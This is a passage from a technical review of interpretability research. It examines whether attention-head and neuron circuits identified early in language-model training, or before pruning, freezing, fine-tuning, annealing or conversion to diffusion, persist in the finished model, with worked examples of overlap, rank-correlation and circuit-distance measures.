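At step 2,000 the model relied on two heads in its last layer, and L13.H7, the head that would dominate the finished model, contributed almost nothing. L13.H7 became the largest contributor at some point between steps 8,000 and 18,000. Accuracy was high both before and after, so a behavioural test would not have revealed the change.

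With a cut-off of 10%, the final circuit has two heads, L13.H7 and L15.H2. A search at step 2,000 would have returned L15.H7 and L15.H2, for a recall and precision of 1/2 and an overlap of 1/3. By step 5,000, only 3.5% of the way through the run, a search would have returned both final heads and one other, for complete recall and a precision of 2/3. However, it would have ranked L13.H7, the more important head in the final circuit, last of the three.

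The neurons were steadier than the heads. Of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000, 18 were still among the 31 in the final set, which gives a precision of 86% and a recall of 58%. At step 2,000, the set was too large to be informative. It took 555 neurons to reach the same level of control, so at most 31 of them, or 5.6%, could belong to the final set. Yao and colleagues call this reduction in the number of neurons "sparsification". They tested only set sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the exact counts are uncertain. The counts also depend on the level of control required. At 70% instead of 50%, the number for Pythia 1B rises again at the final checkpoint.

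Many neurons stayed in the circuit while the attention head they acted through changed. Yao and colleagues showed this by altering a neuron at the subject, measuring the effect on the verb, and then repeating the test with one head's input from that neuron held fixed. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the important neurons acted mainly through L15.H7. Midway through, they acted through both L15.H7 and L13.H7, and by the end most acted through L13.H7.

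### When the route changes, does the algorithm?

The algorithm for subject-verb agreement is broadly the same early and late in training. Neurons at the subject encode whether it is singular or plural, a head carries that information to the end of the phrase, and the model chooses a verb. The details differ in two ways.

The first concerns where the heads get their information. At step 2,000, L15.H7 took it directly from the subject, and its connection to the preposition ("near" in the example) contributed nothing measurable. In the finished model, L13.H7 reads from both the subject and the preposition, though the connection from the preposition is about half as strong. Some of the information about number therefore reaches the preposition first, a step the early route did not use.

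The other difference is whether neurons can process the heads' output, which depends on the heads' layer. Layer 15 is the last in Pythia 1B, and Pythia's heads and MLP blocks work in parallel within a layer, so no neuron can process what L15.H7 writes. L13.H7 writes two layers earlier. In the final model, Yao and colleagues identified eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 that respond to its output, some favouring the correct verb and some opposing it. The layer 15 heads found early in training could only affect the verb scores directly. The move to layer 13 allowed an extra stage of processing, although Yao and colleagues did not test whether that is why it happened.

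These findings show that whether a circuit looks stable depends on how it is described. A score for "a head carries number from the subject to the verb" would have stayed high in Pythia 1B throughout and would not have shown either difference. The findings do not contradict the stable scores for the name task, because that is a different task and researchers described its circuit at the level of whole heads.

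### Ten seeds and two loss spikes

Yao and colleagues compared the leading head at steps 2,000 and 143,000 in ten seeds of Pythia-410m and found that it stayed the same in four and changed in six. The new leader was in an earlier layer in three of those six seeds, a later layer in two and the same layer in one, so the move to an earlier layer in Pythia 1B is not a general rule. No model, including Pythia 1B, had the same three leading heads at both steps.

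Two of the seeds had loss spikes, which are sudden setbacks in training, and the leading head changed in both. In the other eight, a low early score may be a warning sign that the leader will change. In three of them, the leader at step 2,000 scored below 60% on the lower of necessity and sufficiency, and all three later lost the lead. In the other five it scored above 60%, and four kept the lead. Pythia 1B fits the pattern, with an early leader at 49.4%. A head that already accounts for most of the behavior may be harder to displace. But this pattern comes from looking back at a handful of runs, and one head lost the lead after scoring 85%. A proper test would fix the 60% threshold in advance and apply it to new seeds.

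The number of neurons needed in the circuit fell during training in most seeds and levelled off about halfway through. In seed 1, it dropped from 462 at step 2,000 to six by the end. The number sometimes rose even without loss spikes. In seeds 2 and 9, it ended at more than double its lowest earlier value.

The most striking turnover occurred in the seeds with loss spikes. In seed 3, the set had 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end of training, with none in common. A spike around step 83,000 damaged the mechanism but not the model's ability to make verbs agree. The early set's recall therefore fell to zero without any drop in accuracy to reveal the change. In seed 4, which had a spike at about step 123,000, only one of the 35 neurons from step 50,000 remained in the set at the end. That model lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and had to relearn it. Both spikes were visible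 in the training loss, so anyone relying on an early circuit should check for spikes after the checkpoint they used.

### General and specific heads in OLMo-7B

In factual recall, the components that help with one fact may not help with another. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, using 160 facts across ten relations, such as the capital of a country or the director of a film. They compared each of 40 snapshots, taken from 20 to 838 billion tokens into training, with the finished model, at 2,731 billion.

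Hakimi and colleagues searched for circuits using information flow routes, a method that starts from a predicted token and works backwards through the model, keeping connections that contribute more than a set threshold. The method needs no altered sentence and scales well to large models. It measures how much a head adds to the result, but they did not switch the heads off to see whether the answers changed, so their circuits have weaker causal support than those for agreement.

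They then sorted the heads by how widely each one contributed. A general head takes part, on average, in predicting more than 10% of all tokens in the test sentences. An entity head doesn't reach that level across all tokens but exceeds 10% on the tokens of subjects and answers. A relation-answer head exceeds 10% only on the answers for some relation, such as capitals, and an answer-specific head only on the answer to some individual fact. A head that qualifies for several roles receives the broadest.

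| Type of head | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The model seems to start with general heads and add specialised ones later. Hakimi and colleagues report that the general heads remain highly consistent with the finished model throughout training, but the counts limit how consistent they can be early on. If the first snapshot has 94 general heads and the finished model has 233, a search of the first snapshot could find at most 94/233, or 40%, of the final general heads, even if every early general head kept its role.

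For answer-specific heads, the overlap with the finished model was only 0.2 at the last of the 40 snapshots, which Hakimi and colleagues describe as the checkpoint just before the finished model. That snapshot is at 838 billion tokens, and the model then trained on another 1,893 billion, more than two-thirds of the run, so the low overlap doesn't show that the heads were unstable at the very end of training. If both sets had about 99 heads, an overlap of 0.2 means that they shared about 33. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.05, so the snapshot contained some information about the final heads, but not much.

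The definition of the answer-specific role also makes a low overlap likely. When the answer is a single token, a head qualifies by contributing once to one fact. Contributing to two facts usually moves it to the relation-answer group, since most relations have fewer than 20 facts. So the answer-specific group consists mainly of heads that contributed to only one fact in a relation, and a small change in one connection can add or remove a head.

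A head can also leave the group by becoming more useful. For example, a head that still contributes to the same answer becomes a general head if its share of all tokens rises from 9% to 11%. Hakimi and colleagues found that specialised heads tend to move to more general roles. Some of the turnover is therefore a change of label, and the relabelled heads may still help produce the same answers. Counting how many of the heads behind each answer persist, whatever their label, would better measure how stable factual recall is.

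Most of the 32 MLP blocks were general at every snapshot. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this stability may result from their method. They used a different threshold for these blocks, 90%. Each block also contains thousands of neurons, so it is likely to contribute to almost any token regardless of what its individual neurons are doing.

Accuracy first reached 80% after about 105 billion training tokens for relations such as capitals and official languages, and after about 294 billion for relations whose answer is a person's name. An early search for the circuit behind one group of facts might therefore succeed at a checkpoint where the model still cannot answer questions about another.

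### Agreement between examples is not stability over time

In OLMo-2-1B, where Li and Subramani found the strongest recurrence across examples in the first 32 billion tokens, it would be easy to conclude that the circuit is most settled at that point. But their measure compares examples at one checkpoint and never compares checkpoints with each other. If Cᵢ is the set of components selected for example i, and S is the task circuit built from all the examples, the measure is

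reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

If every example relies on heads A, B and C at 32 billion tokens, reuse is 100%. If every example relies on heads D, E and F instead by the end of training, reuse is again 100%, even though the early and final circuits share no heads. Reuse can also fall while the core set S stays exactly the same, if individual examples come to use more components of their own.

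The decline after 32 billion tokens might reflect such a growth of specialised components. That would fit OLMo-7B, where general heads appear first. But the two studies used different models, tasks and search methods, and OLMo-2-1B's poor performance makes its early reuse hard to interpret. Comparing the set S at 32 billion tokens with the set S at later checkpoints would test whether the early components last.

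### Explaining a behaviour and editing a component

The algorithm for the name task persists when some of the heads that carry it out change. The account of repeated names, S-inhibition heads and name-movers remains useful when L4.H6 drops out and another head takes over its role. It also holds across Pythia models of different sizes, with small variations. A researcher who wants to know how a model solves the task could therefore reasonably study a checkpoint from soon after the circuit forms.

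The agreement results limit how detailed that explanation can be. An account written at step 2,000 would be right that a few late heads carry number to the verb, but wrong about the finished model if it added that the information comes only from the subject or that hundreds of neurons are needed to register it. A researcher working early should therefore separate the broad steps from the details and expect to check the details later. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more algorithms, in which case even the broad steps might change.

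Someone editing the model needs to know which weights or outputs to change, as well as the algorithm. In the finished Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues could trace almost all of L13.H7's effect on agreement to a single direction in its output, which makes it a very precise target. At step 2,000, that head barely affected agreement. An editor at that stage would have chosen L15.H7, which scored 49.4% then but scores 3.9% in the finished model.

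Neurons may be better targets than heads, since many of them kept their role in agreement when the route changed. They also tend to be more specific to a task. In the finished models that Li and Subramani tested with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' neuron circuits did. For circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 points. But neuron circuits vary much more between examples, so an edit based on one set of sentences might not cover others. The 18 neurons that survived in Pythia 1B come from a single sentence template, which may be one reason they look so consistent.

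An early circuit can help someone editing the model decide what kinds of component to look for and which tests to run. They should then repeat the intervention on the checkpoint they intend to change, and scan the other heads as well. Testing only the heads found at step 2,000 would show that L15.H7 had faded, but would miss L13.H7.

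## Pruning and freezing heads before training ends

Engineers who want models that need less compute also look for the important parts of a partly trained network. They remove parts that seem dispensable (pruning) or fix some of their behaviour (freezing), continue training, and compare the result with a model trained without the change. These experiments show whether a choice made early is good enough to keep for the rest of training. But the choice concerns the model's overall performance, so the results are harder to apply to a circuit for one behaviour.

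### When heads become unequal

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, pruned a translation model at every epoch of its training. They gave each head h a switch ξ_h, equal to 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and scored the head by how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the switch:

I_h = average over texts x of |∂L(x)/∂ξ_h|

If the derivative is 0.3 on one sentence and −0.3 on another, the plain average is 0, but I_h is 0.3.

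The model translated German into English and had six layers with eight heads per layer. At each epoch, Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, lowest scores first, and measured BLEU, which rates a translation by how closely it matches a human one. In epochs 1 and 2, BLEU fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that most heads were about equally important. From epoch 10 onwards, a quarter of the way through the 40 epochs they reported, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the intact model's BLEU at that epoch.

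Michel and colleagues concluded that the important heads are determined "early (but not immediately)", but their evidence shows only when heads become unequal in importance. They repeated the pruning experiment at each epoch without reporting whether the heads that scored low at epoch 10 still scored low at epoch 40. The pruning curves would look the same if a different 40% of the heads were dispensable each time.

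### Masks that stop changing

*Drawing early-bird tickets* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the choice of what to prune from one epoch to the next to see whether it settles down. The paper used image networks, whose layers consist of channels that each respond to some feature of the image. It builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis (Frankle and Carbin, 2019), which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can reach about the same accuracy when trained alone. Finding one normally means training the large network to the end first. The paper found good subnetworks much earlier and called them early-bird tickets.

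After every epoch, their procedure ranks the channels by a learned factor that scales each channel's output. It marks a fixed share with the lowest factors as 0 and the rest as 1, which gives a list called a mask. The mask distance is the number of places where two masks differ, here divided by the number of channels. Suppose a network has ten channels and the procedure keeps five:

| Channel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
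|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask at epoch 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mask at epoch 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Channel 6 has replaced channel 4, so the masks differ in two places and the distance is 0.2. The search stops when the last five distances are all below 0.1, so it would continue here. Once the search stops, the network continues training with only the kept channels.

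This threshold suits a mask that keeps a large share of the network, but it is far too loose for a circuit. If Pythia 1B replaced all three heads of its induction circuit between two checkpoints, the masks would differ in only six of 128 places, a distance of 0.047, and the circuit would still count as stable under the rule.

Haoran You and colleagues trained two networks for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes. Pruning masks from epoch 20 led to high accuracy after retraining. Comparing all pairs of epochs, they found that the masks changed quickly for about 10 epochs, more slowly after that, and hardly at all after about epoch 80. The learning rate dropped tenfold at epoch 80, so some of that late stability may reflect smaller weight changes. Some early masks gave better accuracy after retraining than the mask from epoch 160, so an early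 mask can be useful even if it doesn't match the final one.

The early-bird procedure needed 2.2 to 2.4 times less computation on these images than training the full network, pruning it and retraining it. Its accuracy ranged from 0.81 points lower to 2.38 points higher. The paper's headline energy saving of 5.8 to 10.7 times is less informative because it also relies on 8-bit arithmetic. For one network with half its channels removed, early-bird training used 1,970 kilojoules at ordinary precision, 26% less than the most energy-efficient of the four competing methods. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic cut this to 411 kilojoules, so most of the saving came from the arithmetic.

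On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, pruning had a clearer cost. The table gives the results for ResNet50, a standard image network.

| Channels removed | Accuracy | Training computation, relative to no pruning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.99% | 100% |
| 30% | 73.86% | 79% |
| 50% | 73.35% | 61% |
| 70% | 70.16% | 31% |

The accuracy losses that You et al. list are 0.4 points smaller than these figures imply, so one of their numbers for the unpruned network is probably a misprint.

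*EarlyBERT* (2020) applies the idea to the attention heads and MLP neurons of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. The method chooses what to prune after less than 3% of pretraining, or less than 7% of fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. The paper reports 35 to 45% less training time at comparable performance. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) reports a 7- to 13-fold speedup, but over adversarial training, a compute-intensive procedure that trains a model on inputs designed to fool it. The method starts from pretrained models, so the paper does not show that the same components could be found early in pretraining. Robustness also drops sharply if the method prunes too much.

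Other studies also wait for the choice of what to prune to stabilize. *When to Prune?* prunes once the structure of the top-ranked subnetwork stops changing, and *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) extends early-bird tickets to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

### Freezing heads halfway through training

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that attend in much the same way for every text. Such a head can use a fixed attention pattern, which saves calculating a new one each time. The head still carries information from the current text, because freezing fixes only how much the head takes from each position. The weights that determine what information it passes on continue to train.

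To choose the heads, Li and colleagues measured how much each head's attention varied over a set of N texts:

variance = Σ_n ‖A_n − Ā‖² / ((N − 1)T²)

A_n is the head's table of attention weights on text n, Ā is the average table, T is the number of tokens, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose one head always divides its attention equally between two tokens, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1 in one text and 0.1 and 0.9 in the next. Both heads have the same average, but the first has zero variance, while the second's squared differences from the average add up to 0.64 across the two texts. If the second head were frozen at its average, its attention would no longer depend on the text.

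The main model had 124 million parameters and 144 heads. Li and colleagues trained it on 2.46 billion tokens. At the midpoint, they froze the 36 heads with the lowest variance and continued training from the same checkpoint. To freeze a head, they replaced its attention with its average pattern, stored compactly as a preference for certain positions and distances. Between 21 and 24 of the 36 heads were in the first four layers. The selected heads spread their attention widely and gave almost none to the first token, so they were not attention sinks.

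The variance ranking settled early. Its rank correlation with the final ranking, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.87 to 0.90 at a quarter of training and 0.95 to 0.97 at the midpoint. Of the 36 heads selected at a quarter of training, 30 or 31 were selected again at the midpoint. Choosing heads at random, with the same number in each layer, would give an overlap of about 13. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 36 they would have selected again at the end of training.

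The run was also short. The first quarter covered 0.6 billion tokens, ending before the point at which induction heads formed in the small models that Olsson and colleagues studied. The whole run was less than 1% as long as Pythia's training, so the correlations cannot show whether a ranking holds over the hundreds of billions of tokens during which Xu found heads leaving induction circuits.

Li and colleagues repeated the continuation with other interventions to test whether the choice of heads mattered. The table shows the increase in perplexity over a model with ordinary attention. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The models train on the same number of tokens in the first comparison and for the same amount of time in the second.

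| Intervention on 36 heads at the midpoint | Same tokens | Same time |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the heads with the lowest variance | +0.66% | +0.46% |
| Remove the heads with the lowest variance | +0.81% | +0.11% |
| Freeze random heads from the same layers | +1.28% | +1.24% |

With the same number of training tokens, freezing random heads did almost twice as much damage as freezing the selected ones, so the ranking contained useful information. But freezing saved little time. Each update after the freeze was about 1.06 times as fast in separate speed tests, but half the training was already over. The whole run, including about a minute to measure and freeze the heads, took 184.7 minutes instead of 188.7. With equal time, the frozen model was still slightly worse than the ordinary one. Removing the same heads worked better because it saved more time, and the remaining difference of 0.11% was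 smaller than its standard error.

Li and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters in a single run on 19.7 billion tokens. Freezing a quarter of its heads raised perplexity by a similar amount, 0.51%, and made later updates 1.07 times as fast.

### General importance and membership of a circuit

A head can be essential to one behaviour and still have a low overall importance score. Suppose changing a head's switch affects the loss at a rate of 1 on 1% of texts and has no effect on the rest. Its score I_h is 0.01, while a head with a rate of 0.05 on every text scores five times as much, 0.05. Someone pruning the model should remove the first head, even though it is needed to study the behaviour in that 1% of texts.

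Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from fully trained models and found that the effects on two test sets had a correlation above 0.5. But in each comparison, both sets tested the same task, either translation or judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the correlation does not show that the same heads matter to different tasks.

Variance is an even weaker indicator of circuit membership because, as Li and colleagues point out, it does not measure importance. An induction head should have high variance on texts with repeated patterns, because the position it attends to changes from text to text. The freezing rule would therefore tend not to freeze it, whether or not the model needed it. In a longer experiment, they compared the variance rule with the importance score I_h. Each selected 36 heads to remove, but only 19 to 21 heads were in both sets.

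Models with similar overall performance can also differ greatly in one ability. In that experiment, Li and colleagues froze or removed heads after 5,000 updates and continued training. They then taught the models to recall values paired with earlier keys, a task similar to induction. All the models learned to recall eight pairs. With 64 pairs, the frozen model was 54% accurate, while the ordinary and pruned models were between 26% and 29% accurate. Yet the frozen model's perplexity was slightly worse than the ordinary model's. When they froze the heads halfway through the shorter run, the advantage with 64 pairs was much smaller (28% compared with 24%) and uncertain.

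A high rank correlation is no guarantee for a small circuit either. Take an invented model with 20 heads, in which the top three all change:

| Head | A | B | C | D | E | F | Other 14 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 20 |
| Final rank | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | unchanged |

Each of the first six heads moves by three places, so the squared differences in rank, d², add up to 54. With n heads, the rank correlation is

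ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 324/7,980 = 0.96.

This is as high as the correlation at the midpoint in the freezing study. But if the circuit consisted of the top three heads, picking heads by the early ranking would have missed all three. In a model with 144 heads, the same change at the top of the ranking would give a correlation of 0.9999. A change like the one in Pythia 1B's agreement circuit, where a new head became the top head, could therefore barely change the correlation.

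### How training makes up for the loss

When a head is removed or frozen during training, the rest of the network can adapt. When Li and colleagues froze 36 heads at the midpoint, perplexity immediately rose by about 5%, but after the remaining 2,500 updates the increase was only 0.67%. Freezing a quarter of the heads at the end, with no further training, raised perplexity by 8.2%. The finished model therefore relied on the variation in even its least variable heads, although a model trained without that variation performed almost as well.

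The immediate damage from freezing heads did not predict which set would do better after further training. Li and colleagues tried another selection rule, based on how much freezing a head would change the direction of its layer's output. The resulting set shared 23 of its 36 heads with the low-variance set and initially raised perplexity by less, 4.1% compared with 5.1%. After further training, the increase was larger for the new set, at 0.79% compared with 0.67% for the low-variance set. Successful further training shows that the network could adapt to the choice of heads, but it does not show that those heads were unimportant.

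A network can also do well if the heads are missing from the start. For one seed, Li and colleagues took the 36 low-variance heads identified in a run of 5,000 updates and trained a new model without them for 7,500 updates. The other heads learned to work without them, and the model reached a perplexity of 22.68, compared with 23.05 for the model that had the same heads removed after 5,000 updates.

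The early-bird experiments support the same conclusion. You et al. kept the channels that the mask selected, reset their weights to new random values and retrained them. In VGG16, one of the two image networks, with half the channels removed, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.23%, compared with 93.26% when they kept the learned weights. On CIFAR-100, resetting the weights lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. After a reset, the channels within a layer of VGG16 are interchangeable, so the mask affects the result only through the number of channels it leaves in each layer. The CIFAR-10 result therefore provides almost no evidence that the procedure had found the right individual channels.

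Prasanna and colleagues (2020), whose results *EarlyBERT* summarises, found that BERT subnetworks deliberately built from supposedly bad components performed about as well after fine-tuning as those built from supposedly good ones.

To test whether an early selection of heads predicts which heads a model will rely on, a researcher needs a copy of the model trained without pruning or freezing. Li and colleagues trained such copies from the same checkpoints as their frozen models, so the test would need little new training. In the finished copy, a researcher could ablate the heads selected at a quarter of training and compare the effect with that of ablating random heads from the same layers. Repeating this comparison on a particular task, such as induction, would show whether heads that seem dispensable overall belong to a circuit for that task.

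## What later training does to a circuit found earlier

Developers rarely stop training a model at the end of main pretraining. They may continue training it on other text, anneal it on curated data, fine-tune it for particular tasks or change how it generates text. A circuit found during pretraining might therefore describe a model that few people use. Most of the evidence on how later training affects circuits comes from studies that each cover a single stage, in different models.

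### New text and annealing

In continued pretraining, the model still learns to predict the next token, and only the data changes. The change can be small, as when Xu switched the 124-million-parameter model from FineWeb to OpenWebText, two collections of English web text. This is a weak test of a circuit, because predicting the new text requires much the same behaviour as predicting the old. Switching to source code or another language would be a harder test. Either experiment needs a copy of the model that trains equally long on the old data, since some heads stopped being part of Pythia's induction circuit even though the dataset stayed the same.

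Annealing can change a model's abilities quickly. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to extract circuits from eight checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B's main pretraining run and from two annealed versions. The main run covered about 4 trillion tokens, and each annealed version trained on about 51 billion more, or 1.3% of the main run. Accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on easy science questions, and from 38% to 98% on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Before annealing, the model had little ability on the first two tasks for a circuit to explain.

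On the name task, the model's dependence on its circuit seemed to fall. Li and Subramani measure this as

necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / accuracy of the intact model.

Random ablation removes components outside the circuit, matched to it in number and type. If accuracy is 80% for the intact model, 60% after random ablation and 12% after circuit ablation, necessity is (60 − 12)/80, or 60%. For circuits drawn from the top 30% of components, necessity on the name task was 50 to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of main pretraining. After annealing it was 9 to 13%. Li and Subramani warn about accuracy near chance for addition, the science questions and the colour questions, but not for the name task.

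The fall in necessity still does not show that annealing replaced the circuit, because necessity also drops if random ablation becomes more harmful. In the example above, if random ablation left 20% instead of 60%, necessity would be 10%, even though removing the circuit did as much damage as before. This is plausible in a model with only 272 components, where Li and Subramani found that removing a handful at random already lowers accuracy substantially.

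The circuit may also have shrunk. It includes only components that rank highly in at least 95% of the examples. When Li and Subramani used the top 10% of components, or about 27 per example, the circuit had between five and seven components (19 to 26% of each example's selection) late in main pretraining and about two (7%) after annealing. If the larger circuits shrank in the same way, the ablation after annealing removed less of the model.

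Both figures describe circuits extracted separately at each checkpoint, so ablating the earlier circuit's components in the annealed model would test more directly whether they still matter.

### Fine-tuning on tasks the model cannot yet do

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies, including *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash and colleagues, 2024), as finding that fine-tuning only adds some components to a circuit. If so, a circuit found before fine-tuning would have perfect precision but incomplete recall, because all its components would still belong to the circuit afterward but it would lack the added ones.

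Wang and colleagues object that such studies often chose tasks the model could already do, or fine-tuned it on general data. They cite GPT-2, which is about 98% accurate on the name task before any fine-tuning. They therefore chose five kinds of mathematical problem on which the models started with low accuracy, including arithmetic, number sequences and least common multiples. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They used EAP-IG to select the top 5% of connections at the start and at ten later checkpoints.

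To measure change, they counted the components or connections that entered or left the circuit between neighbouring checkpoints:

change rate = average number of changes per interval / number in the initial circuit.

Connections changed at two to three times the rate of components in the three highlighted tasks. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, connections changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little.

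A circuit can keep every component and still lose all its original connections. Suppose head A sends information to head C, and head B sends information to head D. If fine-tuning makes A send to D and B send to C instead, the component overlap is 1 and the connection overlap is 0. Comparing only the lists of heads would miss this change.

The number of changes per interval fell as fine-tuning went on, which Wang and colleagues interpret as convergence. But both measures compare neighbouring checkpoints, so they do not show how much of the initial circuit remained.

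The initial circuits are also open to doubt, since a search can return a meaningless circuit when a model performs badly. Wang and colleagues respond that their circuits reproduced more than 80% of the full model's performance on most tasks, even before fine-tuning, and 77.5% on addition and subtraction. When they altered between 10% and 90% of the examples and repeated the search, the connections also changed less in the pretrained model than in one with random weights.

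This shows that the initial circuits were not pure noise, but they may still have consisted of general-purpose components. EAP-IG often selects the same components for different tasks, so it could return similar circuits for altered sums without capturing how the model adds. In that case, some of the change during fine-tuning would come from an arithmetic circuit forming for the first time rather than from an old one being rewired.

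Wang and colleagues also gave more trainable parameters to the layers whose connections changed most during fine-tuning, which improved results by an average of 2.46% over standard LoRA with a similar number of parameters. They could not have identified these layers from the initial circuit alone.

### Training only the parts that mattered before

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests a common use of circuits. Some methods locate the components behind a skill and train only those, freezing everything else. This assumes that the circuit before the update is a good guide to the one the model will need afterwards.

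To see how circuits change without any freezing, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on a target task while also training them to keep their performance on science questions. They define two measures. Circuit distance adds up the changes in how much each connection matters:

circuit distance = Σ |effect after training − effect before training|

Patching each connection measures its effect. Circuit stability is the rank correlation between the connections' effects in two random samples, each containing a fifth of the examples. Like Li and Subramani's reuse measure, it compares samples at one checkpoint, so it does not measure change over time, despite its name.

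The table gives results for Mistral-7B. For the first three tasks, Chen and colleagues kept only examples that the model already answered correctly. Distances are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Target task | Initial accuracy | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 100% | 0.80 | 0.89 | −3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 1.05 | 0.74 | −7 |
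| Resolving ambiguous references | 100% | 1.06 | 0.82 | −6 |
| Boolean logic | below 40% | 1.35 | 1.11 | +39 |
| Arithmetic | below 40% | 1.67 | 0.67 | +33 |
| Grammatical agreement | below 40% | 1.89 | 0.98 | +30 |

On average, attention changed about 60% as much in tasks the model had mastered as in tasks it had not. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits migrate even when there is nothing left to learn. They also say that attention consistently changes more than the MLP blocks do, but their results for the pronoun task are an exception.

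Circuit distance cannot by itself establish migration, because it also rises when an existing circuit gets stronger. Take three connections with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If training doubles all three, the distance is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. If training instead swaps the largest and smallest effects and leaves the middle one unchanged, the distance is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. Only the second case changes which connections matter most; the first is what Prakash and colleagues' title describes. Chen and colleagues normalise their distances to make tasks comparable, but dividing both sums by the same number would leave them equal. Comparing the ranking of connections before and after training would tell the two cases apart.

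The circuit can also change quickly. In a run with induction as the only objective, the distance reached 1.25 after the first of ten epochs and was 1.35 at the end. Stability fell from 0.63 to 0.16 by the second epoch, when accuracy was zero, then recovered to 0.89. A circuit extracted in the second epoch would have depended heavily on which examples were sampled and described a model that could not do the task.

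To test preselected components, Chen and colleagues divided the model into individual weight matrices, such as the query matrix of one attention head. They trained 800 matrices from the initial circuit and froze the rest. On arithmetic, this gave clearly better accuracy than training the whole model, but not substantially better accuracy than training 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP. They suggest that training fewer parameters made the task easier, regardless of which parameters were trained.

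They repeated the comparison for unlearning, which trains a model to lose an ability or some knowledge while keeping the rest. They measured forgetting as the error rate on the material to be unlearned, and retention as accuracy on the science questions.

| What the model unlearns | Matrices trained | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | all | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
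| Induction | initial circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |
| Hazardous biology | all | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Hazardous biology | random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Hazardous biology | initial circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |

The initial circuit helped slightly more with biology. Chen and colleagues attribute this to factual knowledge depending more on MLP blocks, whose circuits change less, so the old circuit remains a better guide. The direction of the results fits this explanation, but the advantage over random matrices is only 2 points in forgetting and 1.6 in retention.

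Freezing the rest of the model did not preserve the circuit. When the model unlearned induction, attention distance was 1.25 with all matrices trainable, 1.56 with only the initial circuit trainable, and 1.59 with random matrices trainable. This is not very surprising, since the method concentrates all the training on the components it has located. Someone who wants to preserve a circuit would freeze it and train everything else, which this experiment does not test.

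A tie with random selection could mean that the circuit had moved, or that the choice of matrices hardly matters because the network can adapt through whichever ones are trained. Chen and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation. They fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, extracted the resulting circuit, then returned to the starting model and trained only the components in that circuit. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions. The choice therefore seems to matter when it matches the circuit that training would produce, but they had to complete the training to find that circuit.

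Their claim that a larger initial circuit also beats random selection is harder to support. Across sizes from 500 to 4,000 matrices, arithmetic accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 for the initial circuit and from 0.72 to 0.75 for random selections. The sizes they consider best, 3,000 to 3,500, already cover nearly 80% of the available matrices, leaving few to freeze.

### Changing how the model generates text

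A more radical form of further training turns an autoregressive model, which writes from left to right, into a masked diffusion model. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such conversions, Qwen2.5-7B into Dream and LLaMA-2-7B into DiffuLLaMA.

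They selected the 1,000 connections with the largest EAP-IG scores in each model, using 500 examples per task that both models in a pair answered correctly. The table converts each published overlap, J, into the number of shared connections, which is 2,000 × J/(1 + J) because each set has 1,000 connections. The last column gives the average layer of the high-scoring components, weighted by their scores.

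| Task | Accuracy before, Qwen / LLaMA | Connections kept, Qwen pair | Connections kept, LLaMA pair | Average layer, Qwen to Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 96% / 97% | 324 | 162 | 17.5 to 20.4 |
| Greater-than | 96% / 94% | 450 | 102 | 18.7 to 14.4 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 63% / 64% | 367 | 35 | 13.7 to 3.8 |
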